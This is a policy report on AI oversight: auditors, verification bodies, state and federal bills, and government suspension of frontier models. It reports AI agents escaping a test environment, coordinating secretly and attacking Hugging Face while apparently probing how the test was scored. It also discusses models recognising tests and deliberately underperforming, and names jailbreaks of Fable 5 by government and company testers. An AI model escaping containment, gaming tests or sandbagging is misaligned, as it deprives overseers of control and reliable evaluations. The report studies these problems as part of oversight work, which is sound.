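These checks can give different impressions of the same model. Suppose a developer promises to set each new model 20 hacking tasks and to delay the release of any model that solves more than half. Its latest model solves eight, so the company releases it. An auditor checks the records and confirms that the company kept its promise. A reviewer judging whether the plan is adequate objects that the tasks are classroom exercises, unlike attacks on real networks. A tester then gives the model better tools and more time, and it solves 14. An official who saw only the audit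 would think the model much safer than it is, even though the auditor made no mistake.

Capability results also depend on how many attempts the tester allows. If a model succeeds at a task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A developer could truthfully report the 20%, but an attacker who can keep trying would care about the 89%.

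### Who could do the checking

A government laboratory is best placed to test for the most dangerous capabilities, because it can use classified knowledge of weapons and does not depend on developers' fees. But the American centre tests models only with the developers' consent, and the White House has stopped it from publishing its assessments.

A hired auditor is better suited to checking whether a developer has kept its written promises than to judging whether its safety measures are adequate. Much of the first task consists of comparing the promises with logs, test records and interviews, which resembles what accounting firms already do when they examine a company's financial controls. The second requires more technical judgment, and some legislators would give it to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses for this purpose.

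An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access inside a developer, similar to an employee's. They could help with all three checks and would see things that a yearly visitor misses, such as staff using an unreleased model for work that the safety plan does not mention. Tests of a released product could not have revealed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood Research found when they reviewed its internal systems. The drawback is that embedded evaluators work every day beside the people they judge. They also have a reason to avoid arguments if the developer can withdraw their access at will.

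### The state laws

Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. Developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The requirement starts in 2028.

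The law's critics worried about who would do the audits. The state senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified the qualifications, but TechNet, an industry group, still complained that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments. That objection is weaker when auditors check compliance than when they judge whether a company's measures are adequate, since they can usually establish whether the company ran a test it promised.

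Compliance audits have a different weakness. Developers write the plans they are audited against, so audits give them another reason to promise little, unless the law also sets a minimum standard.

California's governor signed two laws on the assessors themselves on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by January 2028 and to set procedures for designating them. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework in a California State Senate press release. Developers have a small incentive to take part, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit, though the audit does not settle the case. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

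An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent.

AB 1405 covers people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law. From January 2029 they must join a public registry before selling such audits, according to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. The law doesn't require frontier developers to use these auditors. Illinois will require audits a year before California's registry has to open.

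### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require yearly compliance audits, and the largest developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their measures are adequate. The bill went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it passed, it would bar states from imposing new auditing duties of this kind. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists Illinois's law among the laws the bill targets.

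To guard against weak plans, the bill would have the new Under Secretary for AI Security set minimum requirements for them. The Under Secretary would also license the IVOs. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods that the Under Secretary finds adequate.

The IVO would report at least every six months, with the following steps:

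- It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot have it softened before officials see it.
- The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done, or will do, about any recommended repairs.
- The IVO has seven days to state whether that response is adequate.
- The developer sends a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

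If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who would have emergency powers.

This leaves a gap when a danger is serious but not imminent. The bill would fine a developer for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report, but not for refusing to make a recommended repair. The Under Secretary's rules could make some repairs compulsory. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for IVOs, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

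The bill's definition of "adequate" is also hard to apply. Safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% calculates an expected loss of $10 billion and approves. Another puts it at 10%, calculates $100 billion and objects. No existing test can show which figure is right. The calculation also combines the developer's customers, who get most of the benefits, and the possible victims into a single group. A private firm hired by the developer would therefore make one of the most political judgments in the scheme.

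Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing assessors is better than writing detailed technical standards into law because methods keep changing. That is a good reason to let IVOs choose the tests, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should bear. Congress or the Under Secretary could set a single risk limit for all IVOs.

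### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an external auditor or evaluator
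- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems

Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This is a compliance audit, so controls can pass it and still be too weak. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method.

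Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance.

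These dates are in an odd order, because an auditor hired at the end of December may have to wait a month for the standards it is supposed to check, and the board committee could first meet before the auditor has found much. The dates still help outsiders, who can ask each company in January who its auditor is and what the terms of its work are. A company that won't answer either question gives the public no reason to rely on the audit.

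### Who chooses, pays and dismisses

| Scheme | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the assessor | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Presumably the developer | The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | A company that wants an assessment | The company may pay at market rates | Presumably the company; the state can suspend or end the IVO's designation | No automatic consequence |
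| California AB 1405 | The audited company | Presumably the audited company | Presumably the company; the state can remove the auditor from the registry | The company receives the report |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted report and sends it to officials |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | The developer; the Under Secretary can revoke the licence | A written response; referral to the Secretary if the danger is imminent |
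| White House accord | The company | The company | Presumably the company | The board committee is to see that the company fixes the problem; no legal penalty |

Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports the Illinois penalty, which would apply to a developer that broke the law, for example by failing to follow its published plan. An audit could provide evidence of the breach.

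In every scheme, the developer hires the organisation that judges it. Both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules on compliance audits forbid payments that depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a more lenient assessor the next year, and assessors know this. The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs does nothing to prevent such switching.

### The investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion

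Outside investigators had a chance to show what they could do after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities internally when they escaped the environment meant to contain them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026).

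OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

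METR learned far more than Hugging Face, the victim, could have learned alone. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, but the agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records. METR's findings also had practical value, because an engineer who thinks each agent acted by itself would fix different things from one who knows that hundreds worked together.

The investigation relied on OpenAI for computing credits as well as records. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article on the California State Senate's website, says the investigation used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR probably had little choice about using some model, because one person reading 70,000 messages at a minute each would need almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks.

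A model from the attackers' family might share their weaknesses and, for instance, fail to flag behaviour common to the whole family. Investigators can reduce this risk by running part of the analysis on another company's model and having people read a random sample. Paying for the work would be harder, since 25 such investigations at $400,000 each would use up the American testing centre's $10 million budget.

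Only OpenAI could know whether the records it supplied were complete and whether its agents had done similar things elsewhere. When the reports on Hugging Face came out, OpenAI's security team had already documented the Medicare breach, but Australia did not yet know about it. An authority can investigate one incident thoroughly and still not know how many others there were.

An authority could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to send it a digital fingerprint of each day's activity logs. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it does not reveal the file's contents. If someone later altered the logs, they would no longer match the code. This would expose tampering, but not actions that the company's monitors had never recorded. To find those, an investigator would need to compare the logs with independent evidence, such as network traffic or outside companies'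 records.

### When a model recognises a test

Tests can mislead if a model can tell it is being tested and acts differently, because testers usually assume it will behave the same way after release. A model might refuse dangerous requests only during tests, or deliberately do badly at hacking tasks so that its developer underestimates its abilities.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues had AI models judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that given a random example of each, it would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations,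 which is unfortunate because agents can do the most damage.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests. The experiment did not measure whether models changed their behaviour after recognising a test, and recognising one does not always lead to good behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a real company, probably knew they were in a test, because they were apparently trying to understand how it was scored.

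Assessors can make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. But a realistic test of whether an agent will attack a hospital's network needs a convincing copy of the network, which is expensive to build, and a capable model may still notice small inconsistencies. Assessors can also examine what a model does in ordinary use inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test. This is one of the better arguments for embedded evaluators, who could look at internal use every week. However, any harm they discover this way has already happened.

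### Keeping assessors independent

The simplest way to stop developers from shopping for a friendly assessor is for an authority to assign one to each company for a fixed term. A levy on all large developers could pay the fees. The FRONTIER Act would charge these companies for the cost of registering them, and Congress could extend that fee to cover assessments. But the assessors would then depend on the officials who hand out the work. An administration in a dispute with a company, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, could send it a hostile assessor.

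As a compromise, the developer could nominate several licensed organisations and the authority could pick one as the assessor. The developer could dismiss the assessor early only by giving public reasons that the authority accepts. The assessor would still have an interest in being nominated again, though a ban on consecutive terms would reduce it.

Auditors can also have a conflict of interest if they have worked, or hope to work, for the company they audit. AB 1405 forbids auditors from seeking or accepting work with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law mentions neither 12-month restriction, but describes a general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's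 independence. An auditor can therefore probably begin job talks with a company soon after giving it a favourable report. A 12-month ban would prevent this, but it would also make auditing less attractive to engineers who could earn more at a developer.

These rules all make it harder to find enough assessors. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state house, thought some small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Legislators nevertheless delayed the audit requirement until 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time available to build the necessary expertise at roughly a year and a half. Didech may be right about compliance audits, but accounting firms have much less experience drawing out a model's hidden abilities. The accord's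 signatories have only 28 days between the December meeting and the deadline for hiring an auditor.

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would not have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on a client. This avoids requiring companies to hire assessors that do not exist, but if nobody qualified, the largest developers could go without an adequacy assessment indefinitely. IVOs could subcontract specialised work, which would help with a shortage. Congress's Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many IVOs there were and how independent they seemed.

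The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Few firms would accept the work if one mistake could bring a billion-dollar claim. But with this protection, the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence, and catastrophes are too rare to expose a careless assessor quickly. If an IVO overlooked a flaw that carried a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about an 82% chance that the flaw caused no catastrophe in ten years. Smaller incidents and near misses would give the Under Secretary much earlier evidence.

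An independent verification organisation (IVO) could keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did not make. This would reward IVOs for reporting bad news, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable flaw to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Industry can capture the auditing process before any auditor is hired, by shaping the standards. SB 813 requires the agency to include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as AI safety experts, in the groups that advise on its criteria. The accord leaves its signatories to develop standards together. Writing the standards requires the engineers' knowledge, but companies have an interest in tests they already pass. Campaigners for assessment also have interests. A California Senate Rules Committee analysis names one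 of them, Fathom, as the source of SB 813.

Publishing the assessors' methods lets rival experts object to weak tests, although developers can redact much of what the public sees. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier result. An authority could also test an assessor directly by asking a developer to plant flaws in a copy of its system and seeing whether the assessor finds them. The developer would have to keep the flaws secret, and they would have to resemble flaws that nobody has found yet, which is difficult to arrange. But if the assessor missed most of them, the authority would learn that the assessor was weak without anyone being harmed.

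## Deciding who may approve, delay or refuse

An assessor can conclude that a model is dangerous, but someone with authority still has to decide whether the developer may go ahead. In the United States, the developer normally makes that decision. For a few weeks in June and July 2026, the federal government made it for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government had not yet settled what a company must do to get permission.

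### Five decisions that need an owner

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision. Governments might want to assign at least five of these rights: over starting a large training run, using a model for AI research, releasing it, publishing its weights, and resuming work after an incident. They need not give all five to the same body. Whoever holds a right, the law also has to fix its terms:

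- the standard, meaning what the holder must find before agreeing or refusing
- the default rule, which determines whether the developer may proceed or must wait if the holder does nothing
- the deadline for a decision
- the reasons the holder must give, and to whom
- the appeal, including who can overturn the decision and how fast

The table gives one workable set of terms, with invented deadlines.

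| Decision | Possible holders | Standard | Default rule and deadline | Reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | The developer or its board; an agency for the largest runs | The weights will be secure and the monitoring works | May start 14 days after telling the agency | Confidential reasons for any objection; appeal to a court |
| Using a model for AI research | The board, advised by an assessor; an agency above a stated capability | Staff can record, review and stop what the model does | May proceed with approved types of task; must wait up to 14 days for new types | Reasons to the developer and assessor; appeal to a court |
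| Releasing the model | The developer; an agency with power to delay or refuse | The release gives attackers little new help | May release after 30 days; the agency can extend this once | Public summary; fast appeal to a court |
| Publishing the weights | An agency, within limits that the legislature sets | The model is acceptable without its safeguards | Must wait; the agency has 90 days to answer | Public reasons; appeal to a court |
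| Resuming after an incident | The board for minor incidents; an agency for serious ones | The cause is known and an outsider has tested the repair | Must wait; the stop lapses after 60 days unless the agency renews it | Reasons to the developer and any victim; appeal to a court |

The default rules differ because some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A developer can withdraw an online service within hours, but nobody can recall published weights. People who download the weights can also remove the safeguards, so an authority has to judge the model as if it had none.

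Permission to start a training run can depend only on precautions, such as secure storage for the weights, because there is no model to test yet. For research use, a developer's staff and agents may start thousands of jobs a week, so an authority could approve types of task but not each job.

A company's board can act quickly and see all the records, but it answers to shareholders who want the product on sale. An outside assessor is better placed to establish facts than to decide how much risk is acceptable, and may depend on the developer for its fees. Judges are independent of the company and the agency, but they cannot test models themselves and usually work slowly, so they are more useful for reviewing a decision than for making it first. A legislature cannot vote on every model, but it can set the limit on acceptable risk that the other bodies must apply.

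American law already uses both default rules in other fields. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. If officials do nothing, the companies may merge, and an agency that wants to stop them generally has to go to court. A drug company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, however long that takes. If an agency has too much work, mergers therefore go ahead without a full review, while new drugs are delayed. When the default is to wait, a deadline for the agency means little unless the company can act if the agency misses it, for instance by asking a court to order a decision.

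### From notice to public ownership

Governments can take more or less power over whether a developer proceeds. Under a notice rule, the developer tells an agency what it plans to do and then proceeds. In an advisory review, the agency tests the model and gives an opinion, which the developer may ignore. A time-limited review makes the developer wait, but lets it proceed if the agency has not objected by the deadline. Under licensing, the developer may not proceed until the agency agrees.

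In practice, one form of oversight can turn into another. A company may treat official advice as an order if it fears losing government contracts. An agency that can extend a time-limited review as often as it likes effectively has the power to license. If an agency approves every application to clear its backlog, it is running little more than a notice system. Governments can detect these shifts by tracking how often developers go ahead against advice, how many reviews overrun, and how many applications the agency refuses.

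A government could also own a developer or build frontier AI itself in a national project. Officials would then make all five decisions as managers, without having to demand access or go to court. A public laboratory would have no shareholders pressing for a release, but generals or ministers might press just as hard to stay ahead of another country. If the work were secret, few people outside the project could check the decisions.

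The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up, partly because those roles conflicted. A national AI project would need a separate body with the power to refuse its plans. The government would still have to design a licensing system, under which it would itself be the applicant.

A smaller step is a "golden share", which gives a government a veto over specified company decisions without the cost of buying the company. The US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought it. A golden share in a frontier developer could let the government block the publication of model weights, for example. But unless the share agreement set a standard and a deadline, officials could use the veto for any reason.

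### The order of 2 June

In May 2026 President Trump backed away from an expected order on AI security over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). He signed an order on 2 June. It set up an advisory review, according to the text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers could ask whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to the model, and help choose the trusted partners who would receive it next.

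Nothing in the frontier model section of Trump's AI cybersecurity order authorises a mandatory licence or permit, but the order preserves every power that departments already had by law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the framework as voluntary with mandatory implications, and within ten days the Commerce Department had used one of those existing powers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

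On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work.

The same day, a leader of the UK AI Security Institute's testing team reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards, and a universal one works for a wide range of harmful requests. Within hours of getting access, the team had got the model to give harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several harmful steps using software tools.

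Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found another jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans the order did not cover. The order was also poorly matched to the danger, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one, and some of the barred employees might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

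The two sides disagree about what the Amazon report showed. David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts his account with Anthropic's. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor, known flaws.

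Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tried in its own tests, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, Amazon's finding did not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. The British result is better evidence for the government's concern because it involved a wider range of harmful behaviour, though nobody has established that it led to the order. The US testing centre also examined the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. But the White House had told the centre to stop publishing, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the centre concluded.

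The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter that Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

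Anthropic also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it would release current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). So an order about two models gave officials a say over later ones. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

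### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT‑5.6 models to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had requested this limited release and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

The Commerce Department's centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’* reported chief executive Sam Altman as saying the company made "many changes" along the way. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

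| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of restriction | Binding order | Request |
| When it began | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Who had access meanwhile | No customers at first; selected US organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | A small group of partners |
| What changed | A new classifier and promises of cooperation | "Many changes", in Altman's words |
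| How long it lasted | 18 days, until Commerce lifted the order | 13 days, until public release |

A review before release harms customers less than a recall. Businesses had already built Fable 5 into their software when the ban took effect, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that it was delaying defensive work. The review of GPT-5.6 made customers wait two more weeks for a better model, but nothing they were already using stopped working.

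### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a specified export. The department had often sent such letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

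Bloomberg obtained and published the letter on 16 June. Commerce had cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The department also relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether either authority was enough. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the weights or the code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

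The government could reply that a foreign developer can collect huge numbers of a model's answers and use distillation to train its own model. But the same rules exempt the finished, machine-readable form of a program from this kind of export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the original code. Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggests, an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be controlled technology. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it's a weaker basis for blocking all of them. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators doubted whether existing law covered it.

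### Licensing without published requirements

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in June that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary licensing system, and that nobody knew its requirements. The White House denies that its reviews amount to approval. But Lutnick wrote in a post, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Ball's description is close to literally true for Fable 5, because the Commerce letter imposed a licence requirement. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request about GPT-5.6, but it had just seen officials force its main rival's product off the market.

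Ball was less accurate about where the power came from. Commerce used export law that predated the order and could have sent the same letter without it. He also predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, but they cleared both companies' models within three weeks, while still drawing up criteria, as Geo News' *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reported on 8 July. The order's classified tests were not due until 1 August, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

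The missing requirements are still just as serious a problem. Officials approved the models after negotiations but did not publish the terms, so a third company could learn very little from either case about what it would have to do.

The government had reasons for acting quickly and quietly. Fable 5 was already on sale to a very large number of people, the British testers were making progress against its safeguards, and a full public explanation might have taught attackers the technique. These reasons could justify issuing an emergency order before a detailed explanation, but they do not explain why Commerce gave Anthropic no specifics in writing on the first day, or why it never published what level of protection would be enough. Commerce could have provided both without describing the jailbreak.

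The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly that the executive can remove a model from the market without meeting a threshold, publishing reasons or facing an appeal, and that no specific statute binds it. The last claim goes too far, because Commerce cited a statute and a regulation. A company called Legion Legaltech also challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Lawsuits usually take months, so a right of appeal is of little use against an order that lasts for weeks.

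Cato's complaint about thresholds is harder to answer. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the White House's super intelligence task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". That would be a poor test of whether the public needs protection, because a company's cooperation does not show whether its model is safe.

Without a standard, outsiders also can't tell whether the government treated Anthropic unfairly. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The restriction on GPT-5.6 soon afterwards weakens the suspicion that Anthropic was the only target, though OpenAI received a request rather than an order. Sacks says Anthropic had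 first refused a request, which would explain the difference, but punishment becomes a more plausible explanation if he is wrong.

### What a review can catch

A clear standard would still leave the problem of staffing. Suppose developers submit 20 models at the same time, one of which is dangerous, and a review catches a dangerous model 70% of the time. An agency that reviews all 20 has a 70% chance of stopping it. But if the agency finishes only 12 randomly chosen reviews before permission becomes automatic, the chance falls to:

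12/20 × 70% = 42%

Reviews also delay safe models. Suppose every developer must wait four weeks, about the maximum under the June order, and each week of delay to a safe model costs its developer and customers $50 million. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly hold back 10% of the safe models they examine for eight more weeks. If the agency reviews all 20 models, the four-week wait costs the developers and customers of the 19 safe ones $3.8 billion. The expected 1.9 false alarms add $760 million, for a total of $4.56 billion.

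For the review to be worth its cost, the dangerous model would have to cause about $6.5 billion in harm. This figure is the total divided by the chance of catching that model. The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of catching the dangerous model | Cost of delaying safe models | Harm at which the review breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 reviewed in four weeks | 70% | $4.56 billion | $6.5 billion |
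| 12 reviewed at random; the rest go ahead after four weeks | 42% | $4.26 billion | $10.1 billion |
| 12 reviewed in four weeks; the rest wait four more weeks for review | 70% | $6.08 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 12 chosen by a quick screening; the rest go ahead at once | 63% | $2.66 billion | $4.2 billion |

Understaffing hardly reduces the cost of delay, because every developer still waits, but it cuts the chance of success by two fifths. Changing the default from "may proceed" to "must wait" brings the chance back to 70% but costs about $1.8 billion more. If the agency can't hire more reviewers, this seems a reasonable trade for models that could do great damage and a bad one for the rest.

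The last row assumes the screening has a 90% chance of including the dangerous model among the 12. If so, the agency does almost as well as it would with a full review, at much lower cost. Careless screening would lose this advantage, and developers of risky models would have a strong incentive to make them look ordinary.

All the figures are invented, and the break-even calculation treats money lost by developers and customers as equal to harm to third parties. A real agency also wouldn't know its detection rate, because a year without an accident might just be luck.

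### The case for and against licensing

Licensing requires a developer to show that the risk of a release is acceptable before anyone else bears it. This puts the burden of proof on the company that profits from the release and has most of the evidence. Licensing also covers every company, including those that would refuse a voluntary review.

Some of the companies want the government to have a version of this power. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, along with protections against political favouritism. A leading developer might gain from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow, which is a reason to examine the details of its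 proposals. The same caution applies to Ball, who now works for OpenAI and also thinks the industry wants clear rules. He compares it to the cryptocurrency business, where he says even most hardcore libertarians came to prefer predictable regulation to sudden government action.

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Ball writes that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts 26 weeks, a four-week review uses up about 15% of it. Developers would lose less if every frontier model had to wait, because competing models would also arrive later, but foreign developers outside the system could still move ahead. Ball also warns of a wider effect on investment, because companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI services worldwide.

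A licensing agency also has to write a standard that developers can meet. "No jailbreaks" would not work, because Anthropic and probably every other developer would fail it. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort an attack would take
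- how easily other people could find the technique

An agency could use such a scale to separate minor flaws from ones that justify a refusal, but companies should not set the passing score. If the agency compares each model with existing tools, every approved model becomes part of the comparison for the next, and small increases in danger could add up to a level the agency would never have approved in one step. The standard would therefore also need a fixed upper limit. Ball warns that a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September, which suggests that the agency should be able to revise its tests quickly while the legislature keeps control of the limit.

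Licensing can also threaten free speech. People use AI models to write, argue and find information, and Cato fears that a president could withhold permission from a model that officials consider "too woke" or a source of misinformation. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a state board that licensed films must quickly either grant a licence or go to court and prove its case. A legislature could require the same procedure for AI models without waiting for an answer to the harder question of whether releasing a model counts as speech. It could also limit the grounds for refusal to listed dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and forbid officials from considering political opinions in a model's output.

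Those limits would not stop officials from applying a lawful standard more strictly to a company they disliked. To make that easier to detect, the agency could publish each decision in the same format, with the model's test scores, the threshold it had to meet and the number of days the review took. A company that was refused a licence could then point to a competitor that had done worse and received one. Some scores would have to stay secret for a time, but a court could still see them.

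## Limiting the speed of development without stopping it

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means controlling how soon developers build AI above a stated level of capability, without necessarily stopping their work. It differs from licensing, in which an agency judges one model at a time. A developer could get a licence for every model and still build new ones faster than officials, or its own safety staff, could learn how they behave.

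### What the letter and Amodei ask for

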